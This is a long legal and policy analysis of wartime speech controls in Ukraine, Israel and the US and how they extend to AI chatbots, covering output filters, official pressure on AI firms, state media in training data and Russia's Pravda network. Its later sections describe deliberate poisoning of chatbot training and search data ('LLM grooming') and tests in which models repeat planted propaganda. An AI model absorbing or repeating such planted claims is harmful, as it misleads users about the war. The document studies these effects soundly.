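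Under the draft, the telecoms regulator could order a platform to restrict posts that break media law. If the platform left two such items up, the regulator could start the procedure for blocking it, and internet providers would have three days to carry out the block. State bodies would also have to remove related software from work devices. Banisar and Dvorovyi give the example of YouTube failing to delete two videos. Civil servants might then lose every Google service on their phones, and perhaps the phones themselves, since Google develops Android. They consider this disproportionate, even for a country at war, because the block would also remove a huge amount of lawful material, with no separate justification required.

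They also object that the Ukrainian draft would not let a platform leave a post up after receiving an order to remove it. As they read the Digital Services Act, a platform that receives an order must tell the authority what it has done about it, but need not delete the post. A company that disagrees with the official can therefore leave the post up, which gives some protection against a badly reasoned order.

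A further procedure would let any private person who "believes" that a post violates their rights send its author a removal demand. The author would have 24 hours to respond. An author who refused would have to give a home address, which is risky in a country where Russian services recruit saboteurs. A platform that took a post down could wait ten days before restoring it.

Banisar and Dvorovyi suggest that if parliament's real target is Telegram, it should sanction the company that owns it. Parliament would first have to amend the Law on Sanctions to list platform blocking properly and to require published reasons. Banisar and Dvorovyi admit that this option is "far from perfect", and the VKontakte decree illustrates its flaws. But even a badly founded source rule against one company would restrict fewer people than requiring 30 million people to be accurate.

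### An order about answers that do not exist yet

A removal order identifies a post that a judge can read. A model generates new answers for each user, so an order to its developer has to describe a class of answers in advance, and the developer has to find a way to prevent all of them.

An AI company can comply with a removal order by filtering the model's outputs or retraining the model to avoid the subject. Either way, the order works as review before publication. In Israel, a human censor reads individual articles and must show near certainty of grave harm to block one, whereas a filter scores each reply and blocks it if the score passes a threshold an engineer chose.

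In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery case he had helped to expose. Late in 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off any reply that was about to include his name. The block kept the false story from appearing, but it also suppressed accurate statements that named him or anyone else called Brian Hood.

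Names are the easiest thing to filter. Most prohibited subjects need a filter that judges meaning, and such filters make mistakes. If a chatbot received 10 million requests a day and 0.1 per cent of them asked for something the law prohibits, a filter that caught 95 per cent of these and wrongly blocked 1 per cent of the rest would block 9,500 prohibited requests and 99,900 lawful ones each day.

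- It stops 9,500 prohibited answers and lets 500 through.
- The other 9,990,000 requests are lawful, and 1 per cent of them is 99,900.
- It therefore blocks 109,400 answers in all, of which 9,500, or 8.7 per cent, are prohibited.

The company could truthfully call this filter 99 per cent accurate, because it handles about 9.9 million of the 10 million requests correctly. But about eleven in twelve of the answers it blocks are lawful, because prohibited requests are so rare that a small error rate on lawful requests produces more blocks than a high success rate on prohibited ones.

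| Change to the example | Prohibited answers stopped | Lawful answers blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9,500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| Filter catches every prohibited request | 10,000 | 99,900 | 9.1% |
| Filter wrongly blocks 0.1% instead of 1% | 9,500 | 9,990 | 48.7% |
| Prohibited requests are ten times as common | 95,000 | 99,000 | 49.0% |
| Prohibited requests are ten times as rare | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |

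Reducing the filter's false alarms would improve the result a great deal, while reducing its misses would hardly help. Regulators naturally demand fewer misses, however, and a regulator who fines companies for what gets through gives them no reason to reduce false alarms.

The 1 per cent error rate is an assumption, and good filters do better. Early in 2025 Anthropic reported that a filter against requests for help with chemical and similar weapons blocked more than 95 per cent of attempts to trick its model and added 0.38 percentage points to refusals in ordinary use. At that error rate, about one in five blocks in the example would be correct. But "false information about the war" is much harder to recognise than instructions for making a nerve agent.

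False alarms also cluster around the prohibited subject. At the 0.7 per cent rate that Velez and colleagues found for the war in Iran, 70,000 of the 10 million daily requests would be about a war, fewer than the 99,900 lawful answers that the filter blocks. If most of the filter's mistakes fell on questions about the war, the chatbot would stop being useful on that subject, but people asking about other subjects would not notice.

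Human review could correct the mistakes, but at one minute per blocked answer, the company would need about 228 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Israel's military censor received 17,176 items in all of 2025, and this filter would block that many answers in less than four hours.

A government might reply that the percentage of correct blocks is the wrong measure, because Barak's test considers how serious a harm is as well as how likely. One answer that reveals the location of an air defence battery could do more harm than 99,900 refusals, most of which only send the user to a search engine. This is a good argument for a filter on military secrets, where one answer is enough to do the damage, but not for a filter on opinions or disputed claims.

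A general duty of accuracy like the one in the Ukrainian draft would be even worse if applied to AI models. Even their ordinary answers contain errors, so every chatbot company would break the law daily, and officials could choose which company to pursue and for which answers.

Retraining also causes false alarms but leaves no record of them. A filter can log each reply it blocks, so an auditor can count the mistakes. A retrained model writes a different answer, and no one can tell which of the day's 10 million replies would have been fuller without the retraining.

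### Israel's Cyber Unit

Companies also restrict speech when officials merely ask. In September 2015 Israel's State Attorney's Office set up a Cyber Department, usually called the Cyber Unit, to deal with online crime. A 2017 law lets its lawyers ask a judge to order the removal or blocking of material for a few offences, including illegal gambling, drug dealing and the online activity of terrorist organisations. No such law covers incitement to violence or racism, and bills to fill this gap failed in 2016 and 2018.

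The unit therefore sends requests for these offences. Its staff look for posts that they think break both Israeli criminal law and the platform's rules. They consider how serious a post is and how far it might spread, then report it to Facebook, Google or another company, which decides what to do. Most referrals concern incitement and terrorism, and others concern threats to children, certain public servants or the integrity of elections.

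The number of requests rose from 2,200 in 2016 to more than 14,000 in 2018, and companies agreed to the overwhelming majority, according to the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI). Compliance may be high because the unit refers only posts that seem to break the platform's own rules, or companies may not closely examine requests from a prosecutor. Companies refused some requests from Ukraine's regulator, which suggests that it matters who is asking, although Ukraine's requests may also have been weaker.

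ACRI and Adalah, a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority, asked the Supreme Court to stop the requests. They argued that the unit was restricting speech without legal authority and without a hearing for the people whose posts were removed. The state replied that a request has no governmental force, because anyone can report a post and the company decides what to do, so the unit needed no authority from parliament. It added that this was now accepted worldwide as the only effective method and that the alternative was "total anarchy".

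The Court rejected the petition in *Adalah v. State Attorney's Office* (2021), but also the state's main argument. Deputy President Hanan Melcer held that a referral is a governmental act because the State Attorney's Office, unlike a private user who reports a post, is a "repeating player" that may act against Facebook in other ways. Such an act needs legal authority, which Melcer found in section 32 of the Basic Law on the government. That section gives the cabinet a residual power to do what no other law assigns to anyone. The government cannot use this power to violate fundamental rights, so the case depended on whether the referrals violated them.

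He held that the petitioners had not proved it. They had no evidence of how much speech had disappeared, whether the authors were people or automated accounts, whether they lived in Israel, or whether the companies decided independently. They also had not made the companies parties to the case. Justice Alex Stein agreed. President Esther Hayut accepted that the referrals were governmental acts but thought that, with so little evidence, the Court should have dismissed the petition without ruling on its merits.

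Only Israel's Cyber Unit and the companies had the missing evidence. Melcer noted that the unit did not document the content it asked companies to remove, that its public reports lacked detail and that it had not published its working procedure. He recommended a detailed law and some form of supervision after the fact. A petitioner could hardly prove which posts the state had caused to disappear if the state had kept no record of them. The people who wrote the posts could not help, because nobody told them that a prosecutor was involved. Adalah's lawyer, Rabea Eghbariah, made this complaint in Adalah's *Israeli Supreme Court green lights Israel's 'Cyber Unit'* and called the ruling "a blank check".

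Shadmy and Shany (2021) consider the decision significant but deeply flawed, because it recognised a governmental act but did not require a specific statute for it. Daphne Keller wrote in Lawfare in 2022 that such arrangements take away the legislature's role in writing the rules for online speech and the courts' role in applying them. The state has a fair point about speed, since a call for a stabbing can spread widely before a judge reads the file, but that does not explain why the unit kept no copies.

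A similar arrangement with an AI company would leave even less evidence. When a platform deletes a post, the author can see that it is gone. If an official tells a developer that its chatbot's answers about a massacre are inflammatory, the developer may change them for every user without deleting anything that anyone wrote.

### Missouri's letters to AI companies

Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent letters to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. The letter to OpenAI was about ChatGPT's ranking of presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called Donald Trump's low ranking a misleading answer to "a straightforward historical question" and cited, among other things, the move of the American embassy to Jerusalem and Trump's Jewish relatives.

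Bailey threatened a consumer protection case and demanded "all documents" about suppressing any input to produce a curated response. Post-training consists largely of training a model to favor some responses over others, so the demand could cover most of a company's records on how it built its model.

Consumer law could properly apply if a company advertised its chatbot as politically neutral while training it to favour one party. Customers would have a real complaint, and an attorney general could ask for the evidence. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and one ranking does not show that anybody trained the model to produce it. Bailey also did not write to xAI, although Grok had been calling itself "MechaHitler" around the same time.

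American courts allow officials to criticise a company's speech and try to persuade it to change, but not to coerce it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not threaten to use their legal powers to make private companies punish or suppress views that the government dislikes. To decide whether a message is coercive, judges look at its wording and tone, whether it mentions consequences, whether the sender has power over the company and whether the company took the message as a threat.

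Bailey's letters fall on the wrong side of that line, because he mentioned his power to investigate while objecting to a political opinion. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that having the power to enforce consumer law does not entitle him to use it as a threat to change how a product ranks Trump. In the Israeli case, Melcer did not require a threat and found that a polite referral was enough to show that the state was acting. He then asked for proof that the referral had caused the removal, which the petitioners could not supply.

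American plaintiffs have met the same obstacle. Bailey had taken part in *Murthy v. Missouri*, in which Missouri and others accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue because they had not shown both that federal pressure had caused the removals and that it was likely to cause more. The platforms had their own rules and might have removed the posts anyway.

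A chatbot company could sue more easily than its users, because the letter is addressed to the company, but it has little reason to. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Platformer that the formal rule does not matter much if a company's political incentives are to appease. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not answer Platformer's questions about the letters. Bailey never sued and has since left office, so no court has ruled on what he did.

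Outsiders cannot tell whether such pressure works. FIRE is sure that the threat put considerable pressure on OpenAI, but it gives no example of an answer that changed. The Oversight Board faced the same uncertainty when it tested ten models. *An Export We Don't Want*, by Board member Suzor, reports that when the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to tell users not to protest against governments that restrict speech than against those that permit it, often because protest there would be dangerous or illegal. That may be sensible advice for someone in Bangkok, but for a Thai student in Melbourne it extends Thailand's law to a place where it does not apply. Suzor wants companies to disclose when government pressure has probably influenced an answer.

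Without such disclosure, a company that wanted to placate Missouri's attorney general could add a line to its system prompt telling the model not to rank presidents. Users would see the model refuse but could not connect the refusal to the attorney general's letter.

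## A single official news programme, and state media in training data

A government under attack can broadcast its own news as well as restrict speech through blocks, licences and removal orders. Ukraine, for example, merged its main television newsrooms into one programme. Although this looks like the mildest of these measures, because a broadcast by itself silences nobody, it can also affect AI models. News becomes text on websites where AI developers collect training data, so a government that dominates the news in its own language can influence a model's answers without contacting the company that built it.

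### Ukraine's United News

On 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's biggest private television groups and the parliamentary channel, Rada, started sharing one round-the-clock news programme. They called it United News, and Ukrainians often call it the telemarathon. The public broadcaster, Suspilne, also joined. Each newsroom fills some of the hours with its own presenters and reports. The groups' owners had competed for political influence for years, and SCEEUS reports that both the public and journalists welcomed the joint programme. On 19 March, President Zelensky made the arrangement official by putting into force a National Security and Defence Council decision on a single information policy under martial law.

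The case for a single programme was strong at the time. Viewers got the same air raid warnings and evacuation advice whichever channel they watched, and if a missile hit one studio, another could take over. In March 2022 hackers placed a fake video of Zelensky announcing surrender on the website of a Ukrainian news channel, and it helped that people knew where to find the real president. SCEEUS credits the programme with helping to hold society together in the first months. Officials still defend it on similar grounds. In 2024 Serhiy Leshchenko, an adviser in the president's office, said it prevented a "media chaos" that Russia could exploit, according to KP.UA's *Телемарафон продовжить працювати й у 2027 році*. The culture minister at the time said the programme was not censored.

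The organisers left out three news channels: Channel 5 and Priamyy, which are close to former president Petro Poroshenko, and Espreso, which belongs to a businessman's son. On 4 April 2022 all three lost their digital broadcasting without a stated reason, though people can still watch them by satellite or online. The programme was supposed to add speech, but the broadcasting cut that accompanied it removed some. That cut fails the first step of the proportionality test because the channels had no published legal ground to contest.

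In *Manole and Others v. Moldova* (2009), journalists at Moldova's state broadcaster complained to the European Court of Human Rights that managers kept opposition politicians and awkward subjects off the air. The Court held that a state that runs the dominant broadcaster must ensure, in law and in practice, that viewers hear a range of opinion, and that Moldova had failed to do so. Ukraine could answer that it has derogated from Article 10 and that viewers have alternatives, especially since Suspilne left the official programme in May 2024 and went back to making its own news.

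The programme has become more expensive and less trusted. The state spent about 465 million hryvnias (€10.5 million) on it in 2024. Главком's *Телемарафон отримає ще 100 млн грн попри економію бюджетних коштів* (2026) reports that content contracts for 2026 had reached 713 million hryvnias by early October, with another 25 million planned. The draft budget for 2027 allocates 1.6 billion, although that sum also covers broadcasting abroad.

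In the year the programme started, 69 per cent of Ukrainians trusted it. That fell to 48 per cent in 2023 and 36 per cent in 2024, but was 37 per cent in 2025, so the fall seems to have stopped. Trust in Ukrainian media as a whole has also declined, which probably explains some of the drop. But in a poll by the Rating group, 39 per cent said they distrusted the programme, the worst result for any news source, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Telethon breaks anti-records* (2025). Rating also found that 25 per cent often watched the programme, which the government funds, while 52 per cent often read Telegram channels, which the government warns people about, as Panasyuk reports in *Survey "Rating": the main source of information for Ukrainians is Telegram*.

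### Who gets on air

The Ukrainian watchdog Detector Media monitors the programme every month. In February 2026 it counted 44 appearances by the president's office, the cabinet and the ruling party, Servant of the People, and two by the opposition. Censor.NET's *Telethon "United News"* (2026) reports the government side's share as 96 per cent of airtime, but the figure is a share of appearances. Ministers are bound to appear more often than their critics during a war, and the ruling party won most of the seats at the last election, but neither fact explains a ratio of 22 to one. Politicians from Batkivshchyna, once the opposition party with the most appearances, stopped appearing on the programme after prosecutors opened a criminal case against its leader, Yulia Tymoshenko.

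The programme's omissions are harder to count. Detector Media compared it with Suspilne on 7 July 2026, when a court barred the investigative outlet Slidstvo.Info from publishing a report about property owned by the brother of a senior law enforcement chief. Neither of the programme's two channels on air that day mentioned the ruling. Zelensky also imposed sanctions on Boryslav Bereza, a former member of parliament who often criticises him, including blocks on Bereza's Telegram, YouTube and Facebook pages in Ukraine. One channel ignored the sanctions, and the other reported them at 5 p.m. and 10 p.m. but not in the main evening news. Suspilne covered both stories and had a government and an opposition politician debate the sanctions.

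Suspilne also reported that investigators had searched a drone company but left out that the company's director co-owned Babel, an outlet that had just exposed deaths in an army regiment. One of the United News channels did report the co-ownership. Detector Media chose this day because of its events, so it is not a typical sample. However, Detector Media also lists 11 politically awkward stories since April as examples of what the programme usually ignores.

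Nobody has shown that officials dictate these choices. Detector Media suspects that editors make them on their own to avoid trouble. In its 2024 report on Ukraine's bid for EU membership, the European Commission criticised the programme's state funding and lack of objectivity. The culture minister replied that the state would stop supporting it when martial law ended. Parliament keeps renewing martial law, so a measure that made sense for a few weeks has no end date.

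### How state news gets into a model

Viewers of United News know that it is the official programme, and many discount it for that reason, but a chatbot's answer carries no label to show that state media influenced it. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated whether governments already influence models through the media they control. They ran six studies, five of them about China, where the Communist Party scripts some newspaper articles and selects others. The researchers call both kinds state-coordinated media.

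AI companies do not publish their training data, so the researchers began by searching CulturaX, an open collection of web pages of the kind developers use. They looked for pages that shared long runs of words with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts or with 198,872 items from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. More than 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part of CulturaX. That is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia, or 12 times when the researchers counted Wikipedia's text by the same matching method.

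The matches were concentrated in pages about politics. Between 3 and 24 per cent of pages that mention top leaders or political institutions matched, depending on the keyword, while pages about football or the weather matched at around the average rate. Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, because other sites had copied or reused the wording.

The next study tested whether commercial models had learned from such text. The researchers picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and asked it to continue. Five OpenAI and Anthropic models reproduced the rest almost exactly for between 3 and nearly 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the Chinese web. A model is unlikely to guess ten particular words in a row, so the models had probably seen these phrases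 in training.

To test whether scripted news changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues used it for extra pre-training of Llama 2, a small model with published weights and little Chinese in its training data. They trained other copies on unscripted state newspapers or ordinary Chinese web pages, then gave all the copies the same post-training in English. A separate model judged whether each copy's answers to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original's. If the extra text had no effect, the copy's answers would be judged more favourable about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, they were judged more favourable almost 80 per cent of the time. The other texts also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

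The original model answered in Chinese that China was an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democracy. The model trained on the same number of ordinary web pages still called it an autocracy.

This is the only one of the six studies that changed the training data and measured the result, but it is also the least like commercial training. One of *Nature*'s referees objected that companies mix official text with neutral and critical text, while the experiment trained a small model on almost nothing but propaganda. The researchers replied that official text makes up a large share of CulturaX's material on sensitive subjects, and that they had also tested other kinds of text. They accepted that they could not reproduce commercial training. Models also tend to retain best what they were trained on last, which exaggerates the effect.

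The remaining studies therefore looked for traces in commercial models. If state-coordinated media affects a model's answers, they should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English, because the model draws more on Chinese text when answering in Chinese. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, after the researchers had translated them to hide which was originally in Chinese. The assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75 per cent of the time for questions about China and 53 per cent of the time, close to chance, for questions about other subjects. When a model judged the answers, the share was higher for larger models, at 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus. Waight and colleagues then repeated the test with questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party that real people had typed into ChatGPT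 or Chinese question sites, and got similar results.

The China studies don't rule out that people who write in Chinese simply think better of China than people who write in English, whatever the state does. In the Llama experiment, unscripted text from ordinary web pages also had an effect, though a smaller one, which gives some idea of how much this matters.

### Ukrainian, Hebrew and the Baltic languages

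The sixth study extended beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of its main language. The researchers put about 134 questions on each country's leaders and institutions to four models, in English and in the local language. The less free a country's press, according to Reporters Without Borders, the more the local-language answers favoured its rulers. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or the local-language ones were slightly harsher.

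The 37 countries include Ukraine, Israel, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, but not Taiwan, because most speakers of Chinese live elsewhere. The 2024 press freedom index used in the study ranked the three Baltic states among the 13 freest of 180 countries, Ukraine 61st and Israel 101st. Each country is a single point on the study's charts, so the study supports the trend across countries but not a conclusion about Ukraine alone, and it can't isolate the effect of United News. A country at war also produces a lot of patriotic text that no official asked for, which would make answers in Ukrainian warmer even if the programme had never existed.

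Taiwan's omission matters because the Llama experiment suggests that Taiwan is exposed differently. The researchers trained the model on news in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, and the effect spread most strongly to questions in traditional characters, which Taiwan uses. Taiwan has a free press, but because the two scripts share so many characters, a model may answer Taiwan's citizens partly from Beijing's newspapers.

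The models in the paper are old, so the researchers repeated much of the work on newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Messing, a co-author, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, this time with China added to the 37 countries (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

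The new figures are hard to compare with the old ones because the method changed in two ways. The new test left out questions that a model refused, according to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused a third of the questions. Messing also reports that newer models memorise far more state phrases. But *Memorization Evidence* explains that the researchers gave the newer models an extra instruction to continue the text without comment. That instruction probably accounts for part of the increase. The original method had already shown the main finding, so it does not depend on either change.

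Six studies support the explanation and together make it likely, though none proves it alone. The correlation cannot separate the effect of press freedom from that of related factors, such as the size of the opposition's presence online. Censorship would produce the same pattern by deleting criticism, even if the state published nothing. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments influenced models on purpose.

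Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce online and spoken mostly in one country. United News meets these conditions only in part. Several newsrooms write its reports, nobody has found central scripts, and Ukraine still has many independent news sites. Ukrainian is spoken mostly in one country, though, as are Hebrew, Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian. The last three have so few speakers that a modest amount of official text could make up a large share of a model's training data in them.

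A democracy that centralises its news in wartime therefore takes a risk that television regulators never had to consider. It can close the programme on the day martial law ends, but models trained on several years of one-sided coverage will go on reflecting it, and web archives will pass it on to later models. The damage depends on how much independent reporting survives alongside the official coverage. Ukraine's independent outlets lost a major source of funding in February 2025, when the United States ended its aid to them. Such losses can increase a government's share of the text in its own language even if it censors no one.

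### Russia's Pravda network

Ukraine's more urgent fear is that Russia will supply the text that AI models use. The Pravda network is a group of websites in dozens of languages that republish millions of articles a year from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. Hardly anyone reads them. Researchers suspect the sites are aimed at the software that collects pages for search engines and AI companies, a practice some call LLM grooming. *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot's confident answer in cognitive warfare* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, warned that Russia was flooding chatbots with millions of fake articles.

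The best-known evidence comes from NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites. Early in 2025 it tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, on false claims that the network had spread, and they repeated the claims 33 per cent of the time. *Ruská dezinformační síť „Pravda“ otravuje západní modely umělé inteligence* (Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka, 2026) still cited the figure in November 2026, although the test included ChatGPT-4o and other models that are long out of date.

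Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported a much lower figure later in 2025, in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They tested four chatbots and found that 5 per cent of answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the source was unreliable. They concluded that chatbots cite such sites mainly in "data voids", where reliable sites have published little.

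The studies conflict less than their percentages suggest because they measured different things. NewsGuard chose claims it already knew to be false and present on the network, and some of its prompts imitated a propagandist requesting an article. This is a fair test of what a model can be led to say but a poor estimate of what an ordinary user sees.

Newer tests give an even wider range of results. Demos, a British think tank, analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned outlet founded by the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. About one answer in six supported the claims, 31 per cent used them without mentioning their source, and just over half rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation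 Index tested two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, only on subjects that mainstream media barely cover. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven answers out of ten.

| Test | What the questions were about | Answers that repeated the claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | The war, and claims linked to the Pravda network | 5% |
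| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned outlet | About 17%, and another 31% used them without naming the source |
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | False claims that the Pravda network had spread | 33% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Contested claims on thinly covered subjects | 70–71% |

The pattern supports Alyukov and colleagues. If the volume of propaganda alone were enough, chatbots would also repeat the Kremlin's account of subjects that thousands of reporters have covered, and mostly they do not. But a propagandist can create a data void by inventing a story, so their conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds. When somebody makes up a scandal about a Ukrainian official, the only page a chatbot can find about it at first is the false one. In one such case in the Demos study, a Mistral model confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were mining cryptocurrency at state power stations.

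These tests mostly concern pages that a chatbot finds by searching the web, whereas the study in *Nature* concerns what a model learned in training, which is much harder to correct. Search is also biased. FDD (2026), an American think tank, explains in a memo that chatbots often send users to state media because it is free to read, while many Western newspapers charge for access and block AI companies' web crawlers.

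Chatbots also weaken the EU's ban on RT and Sputnik. In September 2026 Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots gave users content from the two outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). The ban covers anyone who helps to broadcast the outlets' content, including over the internet. It is debatable whether a chatbot that summarises an RT article is helping to broadcast it.

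### Restrict, publish or fund

A state that worries about what models learn from its enemies can try to keep their text out. GDI suggests that chatbots exclude a regularly updated list of sites that researchers have traced to hostile states. This could work well for web search, because a rule about sources is easy to apply and the company can reverse it quickly. But it would also stop a journalist from using a chatbot to find out what RT said yesterday. A milder remedy, which GDI finds acceptable, would let the chatbot cite such a site if it names the site and gives the context.

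Such a list would miss most of the state media text in training data. Only 12 per cent of the matching pages in the Chinese study came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave the other 88 per cent. Removing every page that shares the wording would catch much more, but it would also delete articles that quote propaganda to refute it. To get an American company to do either, Ukraine would need the cooperation of the company or the US government.

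Letting a government choose which sites to exclude is dangerous in itself. The announcement of the sanctions on Bereza accused those on the sanctions list, most of them Russian, of spreading Kremlin propaganda. A government could add a critic's website to its exclusion list on the same ground, and the critic's arguments would then disappear from the answers of every chatbot that used the list.

Publishing more official text restricts nobody, and there is some evidence that it works. Waight and colleagues also asked models about 41 national vaccine schedules, and the results suggest that public health agencies influence models much as state media does, again depending on how exclusive the language is to the country. This is useful for facts such as vaccination dates, shelter addresses or the text of laws. Taiwan has gone further and paid for a model, TAIDE, which adapts Meta's Llama with Taiwanese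 material in traditional characters. Taiwan shares a language with China, and the project gives a model better material to learn from than Beijing's newspapers, but it also lets officials choose the training data.

Official text becomes a problem when it is about the government's own performance. If a hundred articles based on United News teach a model that a minister was right, it may repeat the judgement as its own, and a reader who would have switched off the television cannot tell where it came from. More official publishing would fill the data void that Russia exploits, but it would also create a less visible version of the problem that Waight and colleagues found in China.

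Independent journalism fills the same void with text that includes criticism. When a Ukrainian reporter investigates an invented scandal, chatbots can find something other than the false page, and the same reporter may write about a real scandal the next day. The state could fund outlets through an independent body that awards grants for several years at a time, so that officials cannot punish a story by cutting the money. The grants would need to require, unusually, that articles stay free to read and open to AI companies' web crawlers, since models would not otherwise learn from the reporting.

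This is slower than banning a list of sites, and ministers like it less than a programme on which they appear 22 times as often as their opponents. On 2 October 2026 Yaroslav Yurchyshyn, who chairs parliament's committee on free speech, proposed closing United News and moving 500 million hryvnias, almost a third of the budget line that funds it, to media that Russian attacks have damaged, according to ForUA's *У парламенті пропонують закрити телемаратон* (2026). His amendment failed, and he now hopes the cabinet will find the money, as Коцюруба (2026) reports in *Юрчишин запропонував віддати 500 млн грн із бюджету телемарафону постраждалим медіа*.

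## Disclosure, labelling and rules against deceptive conduct

Yurchyshyn has also called Telegram a "Russian weapon". According to The Record's *Ukraine pushes tighter Telegram regulation, citing Russian recruitment of locals* (2026), he wants Ukraine to either ban the app or make it follow European rules. The second option relies mostly on conduct rules, such as duties to label or disclose.

### Why conduct rules look safer

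An official enforcing a labelling duty has to establish that a machine made a video, but doesn't have to assess what the video says about the defence minister. The video also stays up, so viewers who distrust the label can judge for themselves. Under the proportionality test, a label is often the milder measure that a government has to consider before a ban. In the RT France case, the EU's judges considered a warning banner as an alternative to a ban.

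Russia's law on "foreign agents" takes the same form. The justice ministry lists people and organisations, who must then report on their finances and attach a notice of their status to everything they publish. The duty applies whatever their opinion or subject, so a post about football needs the notice as much as one about the war. The notice drives away advertisers and interviewees. In *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that the law violated freedom of expression, partly because the authorities could impose the label without showing that a foreign body controlled what the person published.

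Disclosure rules can also silence people who need to stay anonymous. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, after the state had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for distributing unsigned leaflets against a school tax.

A conduct rule protects speech only as long as officials can prove a breach without judging the message and the penalty stays milder than the ban it replaces. One of the duties in Ukraine's Telegram bill fails the first condition, and that duty affects the rest.

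### Ukraine's bill 11115

Twelve Ukrainian members of parliament from government and opposition parties registered the bill on 25 March 2024, with Mykola Kniazhytskyi as first signatory, according to Centre UA's *Draft bill #11115 of March 25, 2024*. The bill covers any service on which users run public pages or channels, and mostly copies the duties that Ukrainian media law already places on video platforms such as YouTube.

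The bill made little progress for almost two years. On 22 February 2026 an attack in Lviv killed a 23-year-old police officer and injured 25 people, and President Zelensky said that Russia had recruited the attackers through Telegram. The bill reached parliament's agenda the same month. On 25 March the humanitarian and information policy committee recommended a first reading (UNN, *VRU Committee supported the Telegram bill*, 2026). The vote was unanimous (Censor.NET, *Verkhovna Rada Committee unanimously backed bill to regulate Telegram's activities in Ukraine*).

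Nothing had changed for ordinary users by mid-November, when InternetUA's *Йорданія заблокує Telegram через загрози національній безпеці* (2026) still listed Ukraine, with Norway and France, among the countries that restrict Telegram only on official devices. Ukraine's restriction dates from September 2024, when a cybersecurity body under the National Security and Defence Council decided to ban the app on the work devices of officials, soldiers and critical infrastructure staff, except those who need it for their jobs. At the meeting, the head of military intelligence, Kyrylo Budanov, said that Russian services could read users' personal messages, even deleted ones. The official notice, National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *The NCCC has decided to restrict the use of Telegram* (2024), calls the evidence substantiated but does not present it.

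Tetiana Avdieieva assessed the bill in a May 2025 legal opinion for the Council of Europe, separate from the one on draft law 11321. The table groups the main duties she describes by what the regulator, the National Council on Television and Radio Broadcasting, would have to establish.

| Duty | What the regulator must establish | Type of rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish terms of use and contact details for complaints | Whether they are on the site | Conduct |
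| Appoint a representative in Ukraine, or have one in the EU who deals with the Ukrainian regulator | Whether the person exists and answers | Conduct |
| Disclose owners and funding within 45 days of a request | Whether the platform replied | Conduct |
| Have no owners from the aggressor state | Who owns the platform | Source |
| Restrict material in Ukraine when the regulator asks | Whether a post breaks media law | Content |
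| Stay off official devices and out of banks' services after a breach | Any of the above | Depends on the breach |

At a public discussion on 2 April, Kniazhytskyi said "We do not regulate content", according to UNN's *The balance of security and freedom*. But in the same statement he listed removing unlawful material among the platforms' obligations, which is a content rule. The regulator could fine a platform for each item it left up, without going to court. As with draft law 11321, the platform could not examine a removal request and refuse it.

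Under the disclosure duty, the 45 days can start when the regulator publishes a request on its website, so a platform might never hear of the request. If the platform fails to reply for any reason, its ownership counts as "non-transparent". The same applies if it has declared a Russian owner, though Avdieieva objects that the regulator then knows who the owner is. If the state wants to exclude Russian owners, it should say so in a source rule, so that a court can review it as a source rule.

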